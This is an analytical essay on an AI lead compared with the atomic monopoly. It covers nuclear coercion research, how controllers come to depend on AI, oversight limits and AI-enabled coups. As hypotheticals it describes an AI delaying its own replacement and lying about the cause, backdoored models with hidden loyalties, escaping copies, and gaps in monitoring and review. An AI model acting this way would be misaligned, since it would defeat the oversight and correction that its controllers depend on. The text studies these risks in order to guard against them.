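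The practical objections were serious. American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet programme's laboratories and reactors were. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union thus had a form of deterrence before it had a bomb, because it could answer an atomic attack by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

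Truman also objected to preventive war on principle, and told the country that it was a weapon of dictators. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the speech. A few days later, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

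It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. If Truman held back mainly because he had too few bombs, a holder with a far stronger lead might not hold back. If he did so mainly on principle, restraint would depend on who governs. Ferguson emphasises principle, calling American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s. He sees far less of it in Washington today and thinks this gives China a reason to act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories. During the American monopoly, however, the Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than attack the United States. China may well respond to an American AI lead in the same way, as long as it thinks it has time.

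### How the monopoly ended

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in such detail that the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

Spying could not save more time because the Soviet Union needed more than a design. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which took most of the four years. The United States had published a general account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, from which any government could learn which methods had worked. A country with capable physicists and the will to spend heavily would probably have built a bomb in the early 1950s without any spies.

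American leaders had expected a longer monopoly. Groves had said it might last up to twenty years, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet test came eight weeks later. Weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive particles from it, as the Modern War Institute recounts, but some senior officials would not believe the evidence until they had more. A rival's superintelligence would leave no fallout to detect, so a leading country might learn even later that it had lost its lead.

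The United States still had a large advantage after its atomic monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. That June, North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval.

### The dispute over nuclear threats

Political scientists have studied dozens of later crises to try to measure how much such an advantage helps. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two articles that seemed to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) found that a country with more nuclear weapons than its opponent was more likely to win a crisis. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that nuclear weapons were "uniquely poor instruments of compellence" (making an opponent do something, as opposed to deterring it from acting).

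Kroenig reasons that a country with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore risk one more readily. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 units to each side, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to the stronger side and 200 to the weaker. The stronger side can accept a risk of war of up to about 10 per cent (10 ÷ 100), and the weaker side only about 5 per cent (10 ÷ 200), so the weaker side gives in first. But if the dispute threatens the weaker side's survival, so that winning is worth 30 units to it, the weaker side can accept a risk of about 15 per cent, and the stronger side gives in first. On this reasoning, superiority helps only when the stakes are about equal for both sides.

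Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that most such nuclear threats are believable. Using a nuclear weapon to capture a town or free a hostage would destroy the town or kill the hostage, and a country that used one to win an ordinary dispute would face outrage and isolation. Since the country making a demand rarely has its own survival at stake, its opponent can assume that it will not accept those consequences.

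In *Standoffs*, a later book chapter, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatening country did not have to use force. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and countries without them 32 per cent. When only the threatening country had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent in all other cases. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear countries was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for factors such as conventional strength and the importance of the issue. The results did not clearly show that nuclear weapons made threats less successful, but nothing suggested that they helped.

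Many of the failures were against much weaker countries. North Korea kept the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 despite American threats, Iran kept its American hostages in 1979, and the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. In each case the United States could have destroyed the other country, but everyone knew it would not do so over such an issue.

### Why the studies disagree

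The two sides counted different events. Kroenig used 20 crises between nuclear-armed countries, taken from a database of international crises. The database records whether each country achieved its goals, even if nobody threatened anyone. In 1964, for example, the United States flew Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union complained. The database records this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 per cent of the database's entries involve no coercive threat.

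Definitions of success also differ. Many studies treat the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, because Iraqi troops left Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the American threat before the war as a failure, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the United States had to fight.

In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann also accused Kroenig of inflating the sample. His 20 crises became 52 observations, partly because he counted confrontations from both sides, which they compared to a poll that counts each voter twice. The Cuban missile crisis, for instance, appeared once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. Kroenig also divided crises into pairs of countries and ignored alliances. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the United States had more weapons than the Soviet Union and did not prevail, which counts against his theory. But Britain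 and France had fewer weapons than the Soviet Union and did not prevail either, so the same crisis supplied four observations in the theory's favour, as if the American arsenal did not protect them. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

Kroenig (2013) had started this online exchange by arguing that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be faulty, because some of their results suggested that weak countries are better at coercion than strong ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that scholars had known for decades that powerful countries often fail at coercion, since a weak government that gives in once may face more demands. Their answer is partly convincing. A surprising result is a reason to check the data, but not enough to reject them.

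Later tests have mostly gone against Kroenig. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) describes a study that used the same crisis database but varied the threshold for superiority. When one extra weapon counted as superiority, superior countries did better. When the threshold was at least twice as many weapons as the opponent, the benefit vanished. When one side had at least eighteen times as many, roughly the American advantage over China in 2023, the weaker side deterred it 82 per cent of the time. The proposed explanation is that weak countries often have more to lose in a crisis and so hold out longer. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability, Not Superiority*, found that the ability to survive an attack mattered more than numbers, but warned that Kroenig's sample was too small for strong conclusions. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear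 Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that Logan re-examined both sides' models and found little sign that the nuclear balance affected either crises or threats.

But most of these cases were not nuclear threats. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, compares a country that has nuclear weapons but does not mention them to a traffic officer with a holstered gun, whom drivers obey or ignore for reasons other than the gun. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases since 1945 in which a country made a demand and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found only ten such threats, of which three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and one of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

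| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers | A country achieves its goals | Superior countries win more often |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats, 1918–2001 | The target meets every demand without a fight | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without |
| Carnegie Endowment | Crises between nuclear powers, up to 2010 | A country achieves its goals | No benefit once the advantage is at least twofold |
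| Downes and Glaser | 10 explicit or implied nuclear threats since 1945 | The target complies | 30% |

With so few cases, an observed success rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Downes and Glaser therefore put more weight on how the threats worked. In most crises each side knows what weapons the other has, and a government that fears them gives way early. The remaining opponents are determined, so the size of the arsenals no longer predicts who will win. A surprise threat is different, as when Japan decided to fight on without knowing that the atomic bomb existed and then had to reconsider everything at once.

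A rival that has watched an American AI lead grow for years will have decided long before any crisis what it is prepared to risk. A secret breakthrough could have a much greater effect, but only if the holder could prove it was real, as the United States did with the atomic bomb by destroying Hiroshima.

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the case that most resembles a decisive lead, but none of the statistics covers it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists contain no American threat from those years, and Downes and Glaser class the Berlin blockade as deterrence. The United States hardly tried to coerce anyone with its monopoly, so the record cannot show what a more aggressive government could have achieved.

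### Where the bomb is a poor guide to AI

Sechser and Fuhrmann expect nuclear threats to fail mainly because nuclear weapons are too destructive for most disputes. This may not apply to AI, since an AI lead could provide tools for small disputes, such as a cyberattack that stops a port for a day or drones that free hostages. Governments would be more willing to use these tools, so threats to use them would be easier to believe. But a nuclear power could also survive their effects more easily, so present-day deterrence still limits how much they could achieve.

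An AI lead could also grow faster. American engineers needed four years to go from two bombs to 170, and each bomb took scarce uranium or plutonium. A company can copy a model onto every suitable chip it owns as soon as training ends. Atomic bombs also could not design their successors. People had to redesign and test them, so the bombs the Soviet Union was trying to match improved fairly slowly between 1945 and 1949. Ferguson quotes a call by Anthropic in May 2026 to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. That is at most half as long as the atomic monopoly, but AI may improve much more in two years than the bomb did in four.

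However, theft could end an AI lead sooner than an atomic one. The Soviet Union could make little use of Fuchs's drawings until it had a reactor, but a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run the model the same day. The U.S. government also owned the Manhattan Project and could decide whom to hire and what to publish, while the leading AI models belong to private companies that want to sell access to them.

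The bomb was also easy to hold back. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and from 1947 a civilian commission kept the weapons. If Truman did nothing, the bombs stayed in storage. If a government already used AI systems to run its networks and write its software, its president would have to interrupt work in progress to restrain the systems, and would need to know what would stop working.

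## How controllers come to depend on AI labour

A president who relies on an AI system too much to switch it off may have to put up with what it does. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that person A's power over person B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A provides, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. A builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the only bank in town, but much less once a second bank opens.

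Dependence is usually mutual. The bank also needs borrowers, so Emerson measured the bank's advantage as its power over the builder minus the builder's power over it. An AI system needs chips, electricity and permission to run, and its controllers can refuse all of these, so they start with the advantage. The advantage can shift to the system if they come to need the system more than it needs them, or if it finds another way to keep running, such as a copy on a foreign government's computers.

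### When reliance becomes power

Emerson's theory covers people and groups, which can make demands and refuse requests. A machine gains similar power over those who rely on it only if it can withhold its work or use it for its own aims. For instance, an AI system that ran a country's ports might delay equipment meant to replace it and falsely report that bad weather was the cause. Whether real systems would behave like this depends on their alignment.

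Even an AI system with no aims of its own can leave its controllers helpless if it breaks down and nobody can repair it. Relying on an obedient system can also give other people power over its controllers. A ministry that runs on a private company's model depends on that company, which could raise its prices or threaten to end the service. The American government could face this problem too.

### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

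Suppose an air force lets AI agents order its spare parts. Clerks used to take a week to place an order, but the agents take a minute, so more aircraft can fly. At first the clerks check every order. They find so few mistakes that after a year their commander tells them to check one order in fifty.

The air force then stops replacing clerks who retire, and those who remain forget which suppliers make reliable fuel pumps. The suppliers connect their factories directly to the agents. The agents forecast demand so well that the depots keep three days of stock instead of three months. After five years, the air force can't return to the old method, because it no longer has the clerks, the contacts or the stock. Switching off the agents would ground most of its aircraft within a week.

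Suppose that in the first year 80 of the air force's 100 aircraft can fly with the agents and 70 could fly without them. Losing the agents would ground 10 aircraft. By the fifth year, 95 can fly with the agents but only 20 could fly without them, so losing the agents would ground 75. Better agents account for 15 of the extra 65 aircraft. The other 50 are due to the air force becoming less able to fly aircraft without the agents, a decline it could have prevented.

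The commander's position is worse if the same agents also count the stock and report which aircraft are fit to fly. Chin and colleagues divide the work of staying in control into sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander who has delegated all three to the agents must rely on them to report their own faults.

People may also get used to what a system does badly. Emerson noticed that the weaker side in a relationship often changes its values so that meeting the other side's demands is less painful. He called this cost reduction and pointed out that it can leave the weaker side just as dependent. If the agents can't keep one type of aircraft supplied, the air force may persuade itself that it never needed that type and go on depending on the agents as much as before.

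### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much a leading AI company relies on its own models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) cites the company's stock market prospectus as saying that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September. The prospectus does not define a contribution, so the last two figures may not be exactly comparable.

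Research is harder to delegate than coding, but Claude's share of it is growing quickly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or worked closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

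These shares don't show how much Anthropic would lose without Claude, since people might be able to do the same work more slowly. A staff survey comes closer to measuring that loss. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. If that is right, a typical researcher would lose about three-quarters of their output without AI. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller, but its models have improved since then.

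For some tasks, using people instead of AI is hardly practical. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

Anthropic has not reached every stage of the air force story. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so it is still hiring as it delegates more work. People also still make the most important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that users usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded in November that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

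Some employees are nevertheless losing touch with the work. One told the company that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Switching Claude off would also be very costly for the business. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude has been worth more each month than its payroll, excluding shares given to staff. That comparison values Claude at the prices customers pay, which may be well above what it costs Anthropic to run. Competition is probably a stronger reason to keep using Claude. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless Claude helps build its successors.

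### How much of the work people can check

Suppose a government's AI agents do as much work each day as people could do in a million hours, and a person can check a task in a tenth of the time it would take to do it. Checking everything would take 100,000 hours a day. A thousand reviewers working eight hours each could check 8 per cent of the work. The government would need 12,500 reviewers to check it all, and twice as many if the agents doubled their output.

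Reviewing a random 8 per cent of tasks is a good way to find repeated mistakes but a poor way to find a single hidden flaw in, say, missile software. Suppose the reviewers always recognise a mistake when they see one. If the agents make the same mistake in one task every day, the reviewers have a 92 per cent chance of finding it within a month (1 − 0.92³⁰). If the agents make it only once, there is a 92 per cent chance that the reviewers will miss it. Reviewers could do better by starting with the riskiest tasks, but they would first have to know which tasks those were.

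Anthropic already produces far more code than its engineers could read closely. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If checking code takes a tenth as long as writing it did in 2024, reviewing one day's code would take more time than an engineer spent writing code in four and a half days that year.

The company therefore has AI do most of the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened each action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

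Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company tested this review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI review is an improvement, but it would still have missed the rest.

Controllers who don't have enough hours to check AI work themselves can use AI reviewers, but then they rely on a second system. They could test a reviewer by planting known mistakes and counting how many it finds. This would work for kinds of mistakes people know how to plant, but would show little about mistakes nobody has thought of.

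### Whether people notice the machine's mistakes

Even when people check an AI system's work, they may approve it too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. In military work, this bias can lead people to kill someone by mistake.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images of targets, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard an AI's opinion. The AI's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

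The participants had reason to be unsure, since they were not trained soldiers and the images were hard to judge, but they changed correct answers on the advice of a system that had no information about what the images showed.

Experience with AI may help people avoid trusting it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A government that gave all its officials a short course on AI might therefore make some of them less careful.

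Soldiers have made similar mistakes in war. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

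The army could have trained its Patriot crews differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn et al., 2024) compares the Patriot with the navy's Aegis air defence system, whose crews had more responsibility for decisions. It concludes that an organisation's training and rules affect how easily its operators defer to a machine. But crews need time to question a machine, and the Patriot crews had very little.

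### Whether people lose their skills

Controllers can take work back from AI only if somebody still knows how to do it. Some of the best evidence on whether experts keep their skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

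The study was not a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed. The later period included 1,382 examinations with and without AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill therefore probably does not explain the whole decline, unless relying on AI also made the doctors less attentive when they used it.

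Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, and chose at random which of them could use an AI assistant. The AI users averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI users had finished the work only slightly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas learned much more than those who only had it write the code.

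An out-of-practice expert can practise again, but a government that trains no beginners will have no experts once the present ones retire. Losing its experts would also make its AI less useful. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject.

People can sometimes relearn a skill they have stopped using if its teachers and textbooks survive. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. The academy resumed the teaching in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. People would find it harder to take over work they had never done, such as repairing software that AI designed for other AI systems to maintain.

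### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People who depend on AI might eventually lose their authority as well as their skills. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI does the work and its owners pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens.

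Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. People with less money have less influence over politicians, who may then do less to protect their incomes. AI might also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, so they argue that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

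In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that ordinary citizens could lose influence but doubts that the people in charge would. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders that they were about to lose power, and the leaders would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

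He also objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might achieve more of what they want. They would then still be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, but not by Aguirre's if they could no longer understand or overrule the system.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the institution while its human head only formally approves their decisions.

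British kings did notice that they were losing power, however. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. But Charles's reign also shows how dependence can stay hidden until a crisis. He ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until he needed money to fight the Scots in 1640. Only Parliament could legally grant him enough, and it used his need to demand limits on his power. A president might likewise command AI systems for years without trouble, and find out only in a war which orders they would not carry out.

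Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the pressures that worsen it but leave out those that would slow it down. People would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise against it, and serious conflict might begin before the most advanced systems arrived. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But by Emerson's reasoning, resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist. A strike by port workers can stop trade today, but it would achieve little at a port that had run without them for ten years.

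Davidson's objection is strong for a government that has already won, because without a close rival it has little reason to keep delegating faster than it can safely manage. But it would probably have won by delegating as fast as it could. It would then already depend on its AI systems by the time it was safe from rivals, and would have to use some of that safe period to rebuild the abilities it had given up.

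### What it would cost to depend less

Emerson identified four ways the weaker side of a relationship can restore the balance. The table applies them to controllers who depend on an AI system.

| Emerson's method | What the controllers could do | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Want less of what the other side provides | Keep AI out of some work, or let it advise but not act | Slower work and lower output |
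| Find other sources | Keep trained staff, full warehouses and several separate AI systems | Money, people and chips |
| Make the other side value what you provide | Offer the system something it wants in return for cooperation | The system must want something, and the controllers must know what it is |
| Deny the other side alternatives | Agree with other governments that none will run a copy that escapes | Rivals have to keep the agreement |

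Keeping a human reserve would cost more than relying on AI alone, but far less than the all-human workforces of the past. If an hour of work costs $1 from AI and $50 from a person, AI can do a million hours of work for $1 million. Giving people 5 per cent of those hours would raise the bill to $3.45 million, more than three times as much, while an all-human workforce would cost $50 million. The reserve could not take over all the work, but it could keep the most important services running, train more people and help repair the AI.

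Using several AI systems would reduce the holder's dependence only if they did not all fail together. Two models might share a flaw if they learned from the same data or if the same AI wrote their code. A fully independent system would need its own researchers, data and chips, which the holder could otherwise use to improve its best model. An older model would need fewer of these resources, but it would become an inadequate backup sooner if the holder advanced faster. If AI doubled in capability every year, a two-year-old model would be only a quarter as capable as the newest.

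The delay from keeping people closely involved may matter more than the expense. If it made American AI research a quarter slower than Chinese research, the United States would lose three months of its lead every year. At that rate, a lead of three to nine months would run out in one to three years. A holder with a much longer lead could keep people involved for longer, but it would have to be fairly sure that the lead was real.

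Controllers could find out how dependent they were by switching systems off as a test, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. Switching off one service for a day each month would reduce its output by about 3 per cent. Staff would practise doing the work themselves, and the controllers would see what stopped. The air force with three months of spare parts could run such a test without grounding any aircraft, but if it had only three days of stock, a single mistake could leave it unable to fly.

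## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on people

As AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler depends more on AI and less on the people who used to do that work. A country could therefore win the AI race and end up with a president, a general or a company's chief executive who no longer needs anyone else's consent. Most of its citizens and most of its government would then have less power than before.

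People have often stopped seizures of power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took over Berlin with several thousand soldiers and declared himself chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 opponents of reform sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI systems that flew drones, processed payments and ran power stations would have done what these people refused to do.

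### Why rulers need supporters

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, explain how the need for support affects the way leaders govern. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. The selectorate is the electorate in a democracy, but in a military dictatorship it might be 300 senior officers, of whom the dictator needs 30.

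Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as jobs and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as honest courts. Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend, either on cash for supporters or on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each can get $100 in cash, so the supporters will prefer cash. If the leader needs a hundred, each can get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when the leader needs 50.

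Leaders can pay their supporters less when those supporters are easy to replace. In a simplified version of the theory, a country has revenue R, a selectorate of S people and a winning coalition of W. A challenger could pay each member of a new coalition at most R/W. A supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in that coalition, so defecting is worth (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S. The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than this, and can keep almost R × (1 − W/S). A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 of a ruling party's 100,000 members could keep nearly 99 per cent of the revenue.

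AI could make the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, much smaller. A president who needed five people instead of millions of voters would have little reason to fund honest courts, and could buy all five people's loyalty with a tiny part of the budget.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that the theory treats supporters as too easy to replace, because generals and party bosses often have power of their own. This criticism is fair, but AI could weaken these people too. A general is hard to dismiss if 20,000 soldiers will follow him, but if he commands 20,000 drones that also take orders from the president, the president can revoke his access to them and dismiss him.

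### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. A president might begin with drone pilots, then replace the staff officers who plan operations and the lawyers who review them. Each change might save money and make the armed forces faster. After that, the president would need few people's help to use the forces at home. The AI force could be fairly small, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

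AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve the chief executive when it received a secret signal. If the model later helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger here, because they could replace the employees who might otherwise notice. Amadori and colleagues also warn of "snap coups" by anyone who gained control of a superintelligence, for instance through a backdoor that a hacker or an engineer had planted.

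Another danger is that a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and discredit opponents, and might not need force until very late.

To prevent these coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to make their systems refuse to help anyone, including the companies' own leaders, seize power. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several institutions to the best models, so that a legislature could examine a president's plans with AI as good as the president's. Under their proposals, governments would set rules for official uses of AI, supervise the leading companies, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

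Some of these safeguards would be hard to carry out. If the secret signal were ten words chosen from a list of 2,000, there would be about 10³³ possible signals, so auditors could not try them all and would have to examine the training data or the inside of the model. Sharing access also makes it harder to keep a lead over other countries, because every institution that can use the best model gives foreign spies another place to look for it. A government that feared China most would keep the model among a few trusted people, which is also the arrangement most useful to anyone planning a coup.

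### Who would still be needed

A ruler who replaced people with AI would depend on the AI instead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that whoever seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. The commenter adds that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person power, alignment would seem to be working. That would reassure the new ruler, but only after the coup, which is too late to help anyone unsure whether to attempt one.

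The ruler would also need people to maintain the systems, at least until robots could do it. Data centres need electricians and spare parts, and the most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. A ruler could stockpile enough chips to last several years, but drones lost in fighting would need replacing sooner.

A ruler who needs fewer people can have less power over them if they are hard to replace. Suppose a dictator relies on 10,000 soldiers from a million people who could do the job. By the simplified formula, their loyalty costs 1 per cent of the country's revenue. The dictator then replaces the soldiers with AI that needs 20 engineers, but only 25 people in the country understand it. Each engineer can demand about a twenty-fifth of the revenue, so all 20 together cost 80 per cent.

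The dictator could train more engineers, perhaps with AI teachers, or force the existing ones to work. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a successful bomber as a prisoner. But forced labour is safest when the ruler can check the result, as test pilots could with Tupolev's bomber. An engineer who secretly made an AI system loyal to someone else would be much harder to catch, and the dictator would probably need other engineers, or another AI system, to check for this.

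### What guards and slave soldiers did

Rulers have tried before to depend less on their subjects by relying on soldiers with special ties to the throne. Roman emperors kept the Praetorian Guard, which earned much more than ordinary soldiers. In AD 41 officers of the guard helped kill the emperor Caligula. The guards then made his uncle Claudius emperor, and he gave each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 they murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. Didius Julianus won with an offer of 25,000 sesterces a man, but he ruled for nine weeks, because the guards could not defend him against the much larger armies on the frontiers. One frontier commander, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, dismissed the guards and replaced them with his own soldiers.

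Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry called Mamluks. The Mamluks had no relatives in Egypt and owed their position to the master who had bought them, but their loyalty did not extend to his heir. After Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, his son Turanshah began to promote his own followers over his father's Mamluks. The Mamluks killed him within months, took the throne, and ruled Egypt until 1517.

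The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as infantry called Janissaries. At first the Janissaries could not marry or practise a trade, so they had few interests outside the army. Later sultans relaxed these rules, and Janissaries opened shops and enrolled their sons in the corps. The corps grew from about 8,000 men in 1527 to more than 100,000 on the payroll in the early nineteenth century. Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622, when they believed he planned to replace them, and helped to depose Selim III in 1807 after he built a rival army. Mahmud II spent years winning over religious leaders and officers before he destroyed the corps in 1826, when his artillery shelled its barracks.

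The table lists what gave these forces power over their rulers and considers whether AI would have it too.

| Source of the soldiers' power | Whether AI would share it |
|---|---|
| They were close to the ruler. | Yes. A system might read the ruler's messages, control the locks and advise the ruler all day. |
| No force nearby could stop them. | It would if one model ran most of the armed forces. Independent systems could check each other. |
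| They could act together. | Copies of a model could do so more easily, and none might be tempted to warn the ruler. |
| They wanted money, privileges and safety. | Designers would not intend it, but a misaligned system might have aims that conflicted with the ruler's. |
| They were loyal to one person, so his death released them. | Designers could make a system obey an office instead. Anyone who seized the office, or stole its passwords, would then command the system. |

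Even if an AI system were obedient, the people who controlled its instructions might auction the throne. A small team of engineers who could decide whose orders an army of drones obeyed would be in much the same position as the Praetorians, who auctioned the Roman throne in 193. Unlike the Praetorians, the engineers might also be able to defend their buyer.

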